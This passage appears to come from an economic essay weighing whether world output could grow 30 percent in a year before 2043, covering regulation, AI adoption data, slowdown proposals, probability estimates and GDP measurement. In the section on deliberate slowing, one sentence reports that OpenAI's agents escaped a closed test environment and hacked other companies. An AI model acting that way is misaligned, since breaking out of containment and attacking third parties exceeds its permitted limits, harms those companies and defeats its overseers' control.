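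The emergencies are not conclusive evidence, because each involved a few urgent projects, whereas a 30 percent year would require faster approvals across much of the economy. The foundation's doubts, however, are about sustained growth of 30 percent. It expects AI to speed up growth temporarily, and the more dramatic the speed-up, the shorter it would be. A short, dramatic speed-up could be enough for Barnett to win.

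### Whether cautious countries would be outcompeted

A reader of Caplan's post replied that countries that held back could be outcompeted. If one country grew by 30 percent a year and an equally large rival grew by 3 percent, the first would produce more than three times as much as the second after five years. The gap would affect military power as well as incomes, so the rival would have very strong reasons to relax its rules.

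Nuclear power shows that such pressure can fail when the advantage is modest. By 1990 France got about three quarters of its electricity from reactors, while Italy had closed its own after a 1987 referendum and bought electricity from France instead. The advantage from advanced AI could be far larger, but a cautious country would feel the full pressure only once a rival's surge was obvious. It would then have to change its laws and build its own data centres and factories, all by about 2041, for its growth to count towards a 30 percent year before 2043.

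Fear of falling behind already affects policy, even without a surge. President Trump has cited the danger of China catching up to argue for lighter rules on AI, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). AI companies face the same problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by pressing on, though all would be better off if everyone held back.

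This supports the reader's reply for training AI models. It supports it less for mining permits or doctors' licences, where foreign competition has rarely made officials hurry. The reply also fails if the leading countries slow down together. American and Chinese companies build nearly all the most advanced models, so an agreement between those two governments alone could prevent anyone from being outcompeted for some years.

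### How fast a few countries would have to grow

If only some countries allowed rapid growth, they would have to make up for the rest. World growth is the average of national growth rates, weighted by each country's share of output in the year before. If countries with a combined share w grow at a rate g and everyone else grows by 3 percent, a 30 percent year requires

w × g + (1 − w) × 3% = 30%.

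The United States produces about 26 percent of GWP at market exchange rates. The other 74 percent would contribute 2.2 percentage points of the 30 percent growth, so American output would have to grow by 27.8 / 0.26, or 107 percent, to supply the remaining 27.8 points. The table shows the same calculation for other groups and for purchasing power parity (PPP), using approximate current shares.

| Where the surge happens | Share at market rates | Growth needed | Share at PPP | Growth needed |
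|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 26% | 107% | 15% | 183% |
| China | 17% | 162% | 20% | 138% |
| United States and China | 43% | 66% | 35% | 80% |
| All advanced economies | 60% | 48% | 40% | 71% |
| Advanced economies and China | 77% | 38% | 60% | 48% |

Caplan's phrase about output more than doubling in a year is an exaggeration for the world, but it is about right for the United States if that country alone had to raise world output by 30 percent. American growth would then be more than five times what it was in the economy's best year of the Second World War.

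Rapid growth in rich countries raises GWP less at PPP than at market exchange rates. If the United States and China both grew by 70 percent and everyone else by 3 percent, GWP would rise by 32 percent at market rates but by only 26 percent at PPP. Whether Barnett won the bet would then depend on which measure the parties used.

The calculation assumes that the surge does not raise growth in other countries. But a booming economy would import more and sell cheap AI services abroad. If this raised growth elsewhere to 10 percent, the United States would need to grow 87 percent instead of 107 percent.

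A fast-growing country's share of world output rises each year, so it adds more and more to world growth. Suppose American output grew by 50 percent a year while output in the rest of the world grew by 3 percent. At market exchange rates, world growth would be 15 percent in the first year and would pass 30 percent in the fifth. At PPP, it would pass 30 percent in the seventh. For world growth to pass 30 percent before 2043, the boom would therefore have to start by 2038 at market rates, or by 2036 at PPP. Growth of 15 percent per head in the United States would settle the bet in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), but it would at first raise world growth to only about 6 percent at market rates.

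### How widely people use AI at work

Gross world product can much more easily grow by over 30 percent in a year if many countries grow rapidly at the same time, which depends partly on how quickly their companies adopt AI. In his post on the bet with Karnofsky, Caplan predicts that AI will take decades to have its full effect, as electricity and the internet did.

American surveys find that many people use AI, but only for a small part of their work. In the table, the figure for all companies comes from a Census Bureau survey described in IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*, and the figure for large companies comes from Willison's (2026) *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The shares of employees come from a Gallup poll reported in Kemp's (2026) *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, and the shares of working hours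 come from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*.

| United States, August to early November 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Companies that use AI | 24% |
| Companies with 250 or more employees that use AI | 41% |
| Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Employees who use AI at work every day | 16% |
| Working hours spent using generative AI | 5.3% |
| Working hours that generative AI saves | 2.1% |

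The Census figure is less reliable than usual because the bureau had just replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its questions, following an order from Trump. In the first survey with the new wording, the share of companies that did not know whether they used it rose from 9.6 to 13.9 percent, though nobody has shown that the wording caused the increase. Before the change, use among large companies had climbed steadily from about 30 percent in February.

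If workers spent all the saved time on equally useful work and labour received 60 percent of income, a 2.1 percent saving in working hours would raise output by about 1.3 percent. A 30 percent rise would require AI to save about 35 percent of all working hours, almost all of it within one year. Exame's *Quanto do seu dia já passa por IA?* (2026) reports that the share of hours spent using AI fell from 6.3 percent in the second quarter to 5.3 percent in the third. The hours are workers' own estimates, so a single fall may not mean much.

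Wider use of today's AI tools would raise output, but not by 30 percent in a year. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) finds that in most of the tasks where people use AI, fewer than half of the workers who do the task use it. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38,375 adults, finds that 9 percent of workers save at least eight hours a week and account for more than half of all the time saved. If every worker saved eight hours out of forty, output would rise by about 14 percent, less than half of what Barnett needs. Many of the workers who now save less than eight hours have manual jobs in which today's AI could not save nearly that much.

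Other countries show a similar pattern. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, 20 percent of companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, according to IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026). The share was 52 percent among companies with at least 250 employees, and the OECD expects the gap to persist until 2030.

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). Sixty-nine percent of their companies used AI, far more than in the Census survey, probably because the mix of companies was different. Nine in ten executives said AI had not affected productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. According to 24 Chasa's *Парадоксът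 на 2026* (2026), an October revision covering seven countries found that AI had added 0.2 percentage points to yearly productivity growth.

### Electricity, computers and AI agents

Small productivity gains from AI so far are weak evidence about the late 2030s, because earlier technologies also spread long before they raised productivity. The economist Paul David found that electricity did little for the productivity of American factories until the 1920s, about four decades after it became available. As 24 Chasa recounts, owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and left everything else where it was, and the large gains came when they later redesigned their factories.

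Harvard University estimates that generative AI reached about 44 percent of workers in a third of the time that personal computers took. If the delay before productivity rises also shrank to a third of electricity's four decades, it would last about 13 years. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the large gains would arrive around 2036, before the 2043 deadline. But a shorter delay would only make the gains arrive sooner, and electricity never caused annual growth near 30 percent, even in its best decade.

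AI agents could shorten the delay further. A company can give an agent the same software, accounts and written instructions as a new employee, so it may not have to redesign its offices first. Agents could also do much of the reorganising themselves, for instance by connecting old computer systems or rewriting procedures. Some new companies might use agents from the first day and take customers from slower rivals. Yotzov and colleagues find that younger companies already use AI more.

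Agents would help less with other obstacles. Besides the difficulty of fitting AI into existing systems, the OECD's list for smaller companies includes lack of money, lack of skilled staff and uncertainty about the law. Checking also takes time. Exame reports that 21 percent of frequent users in Gallup's poll said they now spend more time reviewing and correcting work. More reliable agents would need less checking, but doctors and engineers would still have to sign off on results for which the law holds them responsible. So agents could plausibly cut the delay to a few years in ordinary office work, while licensed professions and physical industries took much longer.

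### Deliberate slowing

In a passage that Caplan quotes, Barnett expects much faster growth unless people coordinate to slow it. His bets contain no such exception, so he would lose them if people did slow growth this way, even if he were right about the economics.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked at least two other companies. Axios reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training. The signatories want the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development (CNN 2026, *Employees at the world’s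 biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). OpenAI endorsed this aim in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

The statement concerns tools for a slowdown that may become necessary later, so it does not itself delay anything. But if those tools let governments verify that their rivals were also holding back, governments would have less reason to fear being outcompeted, and a joint slowdown could last for years.

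Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable but outlines a law to slow development. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists its main provisions, which include risk assessments, outside tests, evaluators inside the companies, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help develop its successors. The government could also block models that had become too capable for the safeguards.

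The waiting period would probably cause only a modest delay. If eight more generations of models separated today's AI from fully automated research, the waits would add 16 to 24 months in total. Companies could still sell each model to other businesses in the meantime. The rule would matter more during an intelligence explosion, because a 90-day wait allows at most four generations a year, however many AI researchers a company has. The power to block models could cause a much longer delay, since a ban would last until the safeguards improved.

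Anthropic's voluntary steps are smaller. It has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), and plans to try a 14-day wait, InfoCom reports. Delays of weeks would affect the outcome only if a growth surge were due very close to the 2043 deadline.

Congress also has stricter proposals before it, including a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligent AI permanently. If the ban became law and kept American growth at 3 percent, the rest of the world would have to grow by almost 40 percent on average for gross world product to rise 30 percent in a year at market exchange rates. If China also adopted the ban, it would almost certainly delay such growth until after 2042, unless AI below the legal limit was enough to cause it.

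Amodei also supports three bills to tighten export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment: the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chips Security Act. He argues that a larger lead over China would allow American companies to develop AI more carefully. That would slow American AI, which would make Barnett less likely to be right. So would keeping China out of the surge altogether, if the controls did that, because the growth needed from the United States would rise from 66 to 107 percent.

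On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The most common type caps a centre's power demand, typically at 25 megawatts, which is far too little for training a leading model. Some measures apply for only 180 days, and state law often protects projects that already have approval. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reports a ten-year ban in Kansas on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, but that ban would end in 2036.

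The United States has about 19,500 cities, towns and villages, so developers can still build elsewhere, though that takes more time and money. But the opposition is broad. In a survey cited by The New Republic, 75 percent of Americans opposed data centres in their own communities. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. If states or Congress adopted similar limits, the delay could grow from months to years. This opposition resembles what happened to nuclear power more closely than anything in Amodei's proposal does, and it is the best recent evidence for Caplan's view.

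A war or an AI-caused catastrophe could also prevent a year of 30 percent growth. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so a war there could set back AI development by years. Amodei lists AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over the models among the risks. If such a disaster cut world output, growth would count towards the 30 percent only after output had regained its old peak.

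## Whether AI could do enough of the world's work before 2043

Even without political obstacles, AI would have to take over a large share of the world's work within about fifteen years. The world economy now grows about 3 percent a year. To reach 30 percent in the sixteen years to 2042, the growth rate would have to double about 3.3 times, or once every 4.8 years. The last tenfold rise in the growth rate took about 550 years.

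| Year | World growth on a steadily accelerating path |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 3% |
| 2030 | 5.3% |
| 2034 | 9.5% |
| 2038 | 17% |
| 2042 | 30% |

On this path the world would produce 6.4 times as much in 2042 as in 2026, compared with 1.6 times at a steady 3 percent. If the growth rate stayed at 3 percent until 2034, it would then have to double every 2.4 years, and if it stayed there until 2038, every 1.2 years. But most of the acceleration could come in the last years if a few tasks still done by people held output down until machines took them over, as Besiroglu argued against Clancy.

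### Ten conditions for transformative AI

In a 2023 essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made the best-known argument that AI will come too late. They estimated the probability of "transformative AGI" by 2043, meaning AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. This is much harder to achieve than AI that matches people at great expense, or cheap AI that does only some tasks well. They listed ten conditions for transformative AGI and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones held.

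| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent suitable algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn new tasks faster than people do | 40% |
| AI that does one person's work costs less than $25 an hour to run | 16% |
| Companies develop and mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
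| War does not derail it | 70% |
| A pandemic does not derail it | 90% |
| A severe depression does not derail it | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The probabilities of the five technical conditions multiply to about 1 percent, and those of the other five to 38 percent. So the result depends mostly on the technical conditions, above all running costs.

In the online discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, Sanders said he thought 60 percent was reasonable for algorithms because twenty years is a short time and AI researchers have often been overconfident. He also contrasted learning to drive with learning board games. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing millions of games against itself, which was possible because a computer can simulate a game exactly and score the result. A computer cannot simulate a street that well, so car companies have to send out fleets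 with human supervisors. Part of the learning also has to happen in sequence, since an AI must see what its last action caused before it can improve on it. If the right algorithms arrived in 2038, only about four years would be left to train AI for nearly every human job.

Sanders thinks some form of AGI is far more likely by 2043 than transformative AGI. The paper puts the chance of transformative AGI at 41 percent by 2100, and Sanders guessed, without much thought, that it was about 3 percent by 2053. He pictures progress as an S-shaped curve that is still nearly flat after twenty years, and he is much more open-minded about what could happen in forty.

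None of these figures is the probability of a 30 percent year. In *GATE*, growth passes 30 percent when AI has automated roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks, well before it has automated nearly all of them. But transformative AI that arrived in 2042 would meet the paper's definition and still be too late for Barnett, because a surge has to be under way by about the beginning of 2041.

### Whether a chain of ten conditions gives too low a result

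Several readers objected that the conditions are related. In the thread on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, one pointed out that cheap AI and a huge expansion of chip production would tend to occur together, so the chance of both is higher than the product of their separate chances. Sanders agreed that they are "massively correlated" but said the estimates already allow for this. The 46 percent for chips and power assumes that cheap AI exists and would otherwise be much lower.

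The practical objection is that people find it hard to imagine a world in which several unlikely things have already happened, so they tend to set the later probabilities too low. Small errors compound in a chain of ten. Raising each probability by ten percentage points, capped at 100 percent, lifts the product from 0.4 to 2.3 percent. A long chain can still produce a substantial probability. The same kind of reasoning gives 41 percent for 2100, which corresponds to an average of about 91 percent per condition.

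Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, made a more damaging criticism. He argued that the chain treats every condition as necessary, even though success in one area could make up for failure in another. Very efficient software would need fewer chips, and very capable AI could make do with clumsier robots. He compared the method to adding up five random quantities and asking whether the total will be above average. The chance of that is one half, but the chance that all five are above average is only one in 32. Sanders replied that his conditional probabilities avoid this mistake. They do account for dependence between the conditions, but the method still leaves out cases where one condition fails and the outcome happens anyway.

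Another reader noticed that the paper includes five unlucky events that could delay AI but no lucky ones that could speed it up. He suggested three: an international race like the one to the moon, an expensive superintelligent AI that makes key scientific discoveries, and an economic boom that increases investment in AI. If each has a 5 percent chance, the total rises from 0.4 percent to about 14 percent. If each has a 1 percent chance, it rises to about 3 percent. Sanders agreed that including such events is reasonable and produces much higher estimates. The "less than 1 percent" estimate therefore depends on being almost certain that nothing unexpected will speed AI up.

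The same reader thought the 30 percent risk of derailment by war was too high. That estimate is based largely on the chance that China attacks Taiwan, whose factories would probably matter less if chip production had grown massively, as the fifth condition assumes. Sanders called this a great criticism.

Christiano and Sanders disagreed most about research. Christiano thinks automating it would make everything else, including robots, arrive much sooner. Sanders expects a smaller effect because experiments take time and computing power. If research is half labour and half capital, as he supposes, quadrupling the labour only doubles the research. He also doubts that even superhuman AI could replace silicon transistors with something better in under fifteen years. He said that their main difference is probably over how fast AI will improve itself, and that if it improves quickly, progress may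 take off in a way that current trends do not predict.

### How the conditions look in late 2026

Progress since 2023 has considerably raised the odds of the first two conditions, at least for work done on a computer. OpenAI's agents now complete nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff give them, and the length of task AI can handle has doubled every few months since 2023. An AI company can also train a model with new skills in many occupations at once within months, while a person needs years to learn one occupation.

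Sanders's point about slow feedback still applies to physical work. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, but their developers needed well over a decade to reach that stage. Christiano replied to the general point about slow feedback by arguing that thousands of copies of an AI can practise at once. He estimated that 10,000 copies would shorten the learning time at least tenfold, and that this would be enough. For plumbing or nursing, this approach would require thousands of capable robots to practise with.

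The third condition, running costs, had the lowest probability. Whether AI meets it depends on how much computing a job requires. Christiano read the paper as comparing AI with a brain that performs at least 10^20 operations a second, while Trammell and Korinek use 10^15. At 10^15, the chip in Erdil and Besiroglu's example would do one brain's work for about $1.40 an hour, including electricity, so AI would easily meet the $25 limit as soon as the software existed. If the brain performs 10^20 operations a second and AI has to match it, the cost is about $140,000 an hour and has to fall about 5,700-fold to meet the limit.

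If computing halves in price every two and a half years, chips alone would take about thirty years to bring such a fall. If software also kept becoming 2.5 times as efficient each year, it would take about seven. The higher figure for the brain also fits badly with what AI can already do. Christiano pointed out in 2023 that, on such estimates, matching human vision should take millions of times more computing than anyone had ever used, yet AI already equalled people on many tests of perception. Sanders denied thinking that AI had to simulate neurons precisely, and the paper allows for software far more efficient than the brain, but 16 percent now looks much too low.

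AI computing capacity is growing fast enough to meet the fifth condition if the pace lasts. The condition on robots is much further from being met, since the humanoid robots now on sale can do little useful work.

The table shows what the original estimates give if some conditions already hold and the others keep their 2023 probabilities.

| Conditions taken as met | Probability of transformative AI by 2043 |
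|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Algorithms and fast learning | 1.7% |
| Those two and low running costs | 10% |
| Those three and cheap robots | 17% |
| All five technical conditions | 38% |

No derailment has occurred since 2023 either. If the risk is spread evenly over time, the chance of avoiding one until 2043 has risen from 38 to about 45 percent, which would raise the estimate in the third row to 12 percent. That row assumes AI more capable than today's agents, which still fail at many tasks that skilled people can do. But someone who accepts Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's framework and expects AI to master computer work in the next few years should now put the odds closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. Most of the remaining doubt is about robots, chip production, regulation and war.

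### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues at Anthropic have calculated how different speeds of AI progress in computer work would affect the American economy. They divide all work into tasks and each task into single performances, such as the review of one contract. AI may do some reviews while people do the rest. The elasticity of substitution between performances in their model is 0.5, which is low enough that the work AI doesn't do limits total output.

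In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62 percent of American workers. The other 38 percent, from electricians to cooks, do their jobs as before. Korinek and colleagues estimate from records of how people use Anthropic's AI, Claude, that AI affected 14 percent of the economy's work in mid-2026. Using Census surveys of companies as a guide, they assume that people actually used AI for a tenth of that, or about 1.4 percent of all work. The three scenarios differ in what happens after mid-2026.

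| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect in 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
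| Growth of GDP in 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

In the extreme scenario, AI more than doubles productivity in 30 percent of all work, which raises total factor productivity by 13 percent. Higher returns also lead companies to build more computers and other equipment, so the capital stock is 56 percent larger than it would have been. Together these raise GDP by about a third. The gain depends a good deal on how readily investors supply capital. If they respond weakly to higher returns, GDP rises by only 21 percent, and if they supply any amount at the usual return, it rises by 43 percent.

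The extreme scenario reaches only about half the pace that Barnett needs, and only in the United States. Korinek and colleagues measure growth in logarithms, and their 15.4 percent equals nearly 17 percent as an ordinary growth rate. If the rest of the world grew at 3 percent, gross world product would rise by about 6.5 percent at market exchange rates. The substantial scenario is closer to the steadily accelerating path, which requires world growth of 5.3 percent in 2030, but its estimate also covers only the United States.

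The model has no robots and very little feedback from research, both of which could make growth faster. Without robots, AI can never take over more than 62 percent of work, and growth would fade as the cognitive tasks ran out. Research spending rises in proportion to GDP, but new ideas get harder to find, and by 2030 the stock of ideas in the extreme scenario is only 0.6 percent larger than without AI. Korinek and colleagues say that this is probably a lower bound and that their model cannot produce the explosive growth that Davidson's models can. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, more than one economist who reviewed a draft also thought it might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

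Adding a full research explosion to the extreme scenario, though, would count some of the effect of automated research twice. Anthropic says the scenario would probably require quick adoption and AI that improves itself repeatedly, so the assumed leap in capability already includes some of that effect. The model mainly leaves out the effect of automated research on technology outside AI. Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest scenario understated what was already visible in the data. Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities for any of the three scenarios.

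They also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected and fed the answers into the model. The median respondent expects AI to match skilled professionals by 2030 at six of eight tasks, which range from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery, but expects people to use AI for only 40 percent of the work it could do. The typical result is growth of 5.3 percent in 2030, almost the same as in the substantial scenario. Expectations differ widely, and about 30 percent of respondents think AI will save no time even on tasks that suit it.

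### Why weak effects so far fit both slow and fast paths

AI has so far had little visible effect on the American economy as a whole. Growth in 2026 is close to the usual rate even with the boost from data-centre construction, which counts towards GDP whether or not the AI makes anyone more productive. Korinek and colleagues describe the effects on employment and wages as muted, even though people use AI much more than before. They think the effects may stay small or may be the start of a far larger change.

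The data cannot yet distinguish the modest scenario from the extreme one, because AI's estimated effect on TFP in both is smaller than ordinary errors in productivity statistics. With Korinek and colleagues' numbers for mid-2026, Acemoglu's method puts AI's total addition to TFP since it came into use at 0.6 × 0.014 × 0.30, or about 0.3 percent, in the modest scenario. The extreme scenario assumes a gain of 0.45 instead of 0.30 where people use AI, which raises the total to 0.4 percent. Extending the calculation along the curves that Korinek and colleagues assume shows when the two scenarios diverge.

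| | Modest | Extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Work done with AI, mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Work done with AI, mid-2027 | 1.9% | 4.5% |
| Work done with AI, mid-2028 | 2.6% | 12% |
| AI's addition to TFP, year to mid-2027 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| AI's addition to TFP, year to mid-2028 | 0.1% | 3.1% |

An extra 1.1 percent in one year would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary good year. An extra 3.1 percent would roughly quadruple normal TFP growth of about 1 percent, and economists would notice it. Until about 2028, then, weak productivity figures are little evidence against the fast path and no evidence for it, since we would expect them on both paths.

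World growth is no more informative. It would be 3.5 percent in 2027 on the steadily accelerating path, and the IMF forecasts 3.4 percent, both of which are ordinary rates.

If American productivity is still growing at its usual rate in 2028, the extreme scenario for 2030 will be ruled out, but a later surge will still be possible. If the same scenario happened ten years later, American growth would be 15.4 percent in 2040. For gross world product to grow by 30 percent in a single year by 2042, that rate would have to almost double again within two years and spread to most of the world economy, which would almost certainly require robots that can do the physical work.

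## Whether official statistics would record a 30 percent year

Even if machines did most of the world's work by 2041, Barnett would win only if the surge showed up in real gross world product (GWP). Statisticians calculate real output by adding up spending and removing the effect of price changes, so it does not measure technology or living standards directly. Trammell (2026) argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that once robots can build more robots, either prosperity or GDP could explode without the other.

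### From spending to real output

Statistical offices rarely measure real output by counting the units produced. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP, mostly calculates it by dividing spending on each type of product by a price index, according to its *Estimating Methods* (2023). If people spend $14 billion on a product whose price has risen 12 percent since the reference year, its real output is 14 / 1.12, or $12.5 billion.

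Adding up different products is harder, because their prices change relative to each other. In BEA's example, people buy 10 apples at 20 cents and 30 oranges at 10 cents in the first year, and 20 apples at 25 cents and 20 oranges at 20 cents in the second. Spending rises from $5 to $9. Valued at first-year prices, the fruit is worth 20 percent more in the second year, but at second-year prices it is worth only 6 percent more. BEA uses the Fisher index, the geometric mean of the two results:

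growth factor = √(1.20 × 1.059) = 1.127.

Real output has therefore grown by 12.7 percent. BEA repeats the calculation for each pair of consecutive years and multiplies the results, which economists call chaining. The older method values every year's output at the prices of one base year.

The choice of method matters a lot when technology makes one product far cheaper. Suppose people spend 20 percent of their money on computing and 80 percent on personal care. Over ten years, the price of computing falls steadily to one hundredth of its starting level, and people use 100 times as much of it. The amount of care stays the same, but its price doubles. Spending on computing is then the same as before, but its share of all spending has fallen to 11 percent because spending on care has doubled.

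| Prices used as weights | Growth in year 1 | Growth in year 5 | Growth in year 10 | Output after ten years (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those of the starting year | 12% | 36% | 55% | 2,080 |
| Those of the final year | 0.1% | 0.5% | 4% | 112 |
| Chained, updated every year | 10% | 8% | 6% | 205 |

The quantity of computing grows by 58 percent every year. Valued at starting prices, computing comes to dominate the total, so measured growth climbs towards 58 percent and passes 30 percent in the fifth year. In the chained figures, computing is weighted by its current share of spending, so growth slows as that share shrinks. Barnett would win on the first row and lose on the third, although the underlying events are the same.

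Chained figures also depend on how often statisticians update the weights. If the entire change took place within one year, a Fisher index comparing that year with the previous one would show growth of 383 percent, while continuous updating would show only about 100 percent. The difference is negligible in ordinary years.

Computers once caused this problem in American statistics. Whelan (2000) reports in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data* that the economy grew in 1998 by 4.5 percent at 1995 prices, 18.8 percent at 1980 prices and 37.4 percent at 1970 prices. An ordinary boom would therefore have passed the 30 percent threshold at 1970 prices. The Bureau of Economic Analysis had switched to chaining in 1996, partly to avoid such results.

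johnswentworth, in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean*, argues that real GDP mostly tracks goods that technology has not revolutionised, because the others become so cheap that they hardly count. A reader replied that statisticians introduced chaining to deal with some of these problems. The example supports both of them in part. Computing accounts for all of the growth in the chained figures, which double over the decade, but its contribution shrinks even though its own growth never slows.

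Not every country uses chaining. According to the World Bank's *Metadata Glossary*, some developing countries have kept the same base year for a long time. If their fastest-growing products were also the ones whose prices fell most, their recorded growth would be too high.

### Better, newer and free products

A price index should compare products of the same quality, so if a laptop costs the same as last year's but is twice as fast, its price has in effect fallen. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) describes the usual way to account for such changes, hedonic adjustment, which treats a product as a bundle of characteristics and estimates how its price would have changed if they had stayed the same. By this method, the American consumer price index for computers fell by about three quarters between 2005 and 2018, though the amount shoppers paid for a computer did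 not fall that much.

AI is improving much faster than the products for which statisticians developed these methods. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that the price of AI output of a given quality falls by 94 percent a year. American spending on AI computing grew by about 144 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, while quality-adjusted AI production grew by more than 2,000 percent a year. If all the quality improvement had passed into final products, it would have added 2 percentage points to American GDP growth in 2024 and 4 points in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey call this an upper bound because they measure quality by test scores, and a higher score may have little economic value.

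Companies buy much of this AI to produce other goods and services, and GDP counts only final products. If a law firm uses better AI but charges the same for the same contracts, the improvement does not raise recorded output. If the contracts also get better and statisticians do not adjust for the higher quality, recorded growth is too low.

New products bias measured growth in the same direction. A product that did not exist last year has no earlier price to compare, so an ordinary index leaves out what people gain when it first appears. That gain can be enormous. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) gives the example of Nathan Rothschild, who died of an infection in 1836. He was extremely rich, but he could not buy antibiotics because they did not yet exist. Researchers have proposed estimating the missing gain by asking people how much money they would accept to give up a new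 product.

Free services are an extreme case because national accounts record what subscribers pay but do not count free use as household consumption. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) reports that only 15.5 million of ChatGPT's estimated 400 million weekly users paid for a standard subscription in May 2025. Leaving out free use makes recorded growth too low while that use is expanding, and would briefly make it too high if companies started charging for a service people already used.

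### Work that leaves the market

GDP includes a meal cooked in a restaurant but not one cooked at home. If AI lets a family prepare its own tax return, the accountant's fee disappears from GDP even though the family still gets the return. Recorded growth is then too low, at least until the accountant finds other work. A household robot would have a similar effect, since GDP would include its purchase but not the cleaning and cooking it did for its owner. Recorded growth would be too high if families paid companies for chores they used to do themselves.

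Automation can also reduce measured output without reducing the services people receive. According to the World Bank, statisticians estimate the output of most government services and some private ones from wages or the number of employees. A tax office that replaced half its staff with AI could therefore appear to produce less while handling as many returns as before. If such services made up a fifth of the economy and their recorded output stayed flat, the other four fifths would have to grow by 37.5 percent for the total to grow by 30 percent.

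Past errors of this kind have been modest. Korinek and McKelvey accept earlier findings that unmeasured digital goods were too small to explain the slowdown in productivity growth. They think AI could be different because the benefits of computers and the internet depended on people's limited time, whereas AI may replace people. If it does, they expect its price to fall more slowly, because buyers will compare that price with wages rather than with the price of last year's AI. AI's growth could then appear in GDP quite suddenly. On this view, official figures would be least reliable early in a surge and would improve as AI took over more paid work.

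### Why perfect measurement would not settle the matter

Trammell thinks better data would not solve a deeper problem. Growth in real consumption is the average growth in consumption of each product, weighted by its share of spending. This is a consistent measure of prosperity only if everyone has the same tastes and divides spending in the same proportions at every level of income. But people spend a smaller share on food as they get richer.

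In one of Trammell's examples, an economy at first produces only food, and output grows by 5 percent a year. Then somebody invents string quartets, whose output grows by 1 percent a year once they are established. As people get more food than they need, they spend a growing share of their money on music. When each product accounts for half of spending, GDP grows by 3 percent, and eventually growth falls close to 1 percent. People have as much food as they would have had without the invention, and music as well, yet recorded growth is lower.

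In another example, each product eventually becomes free and unlimited, as old books have online, but by then people have moved their spending to newer and scarcer ones. Measured growth stays constant while the output of one product after another soars. Trammell tentatively suggests that something like this helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady. Horii's *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (2025) also attributes stable GDP growth to a constant flow of new goods. If they are right, the long record of 2 percent growth is weaker evidence that technology advanced steadily, but it is also a reason to expect recorded growth to stay moderate when technology speeds up.

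This effect could hold down growth for decades, but it is less of an obstacle to a single 30 percent year. If robots suddenly produced far more of what people already buy, statisticians would weight those products at close to their existing shares of spending. Trammell estimates a 50 percent chance that recorded growth never exceeds about ten times its present rate. That estimate covers all future years and also accounts for physical limits, slow adoption and regulation.

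### What could decide a close case

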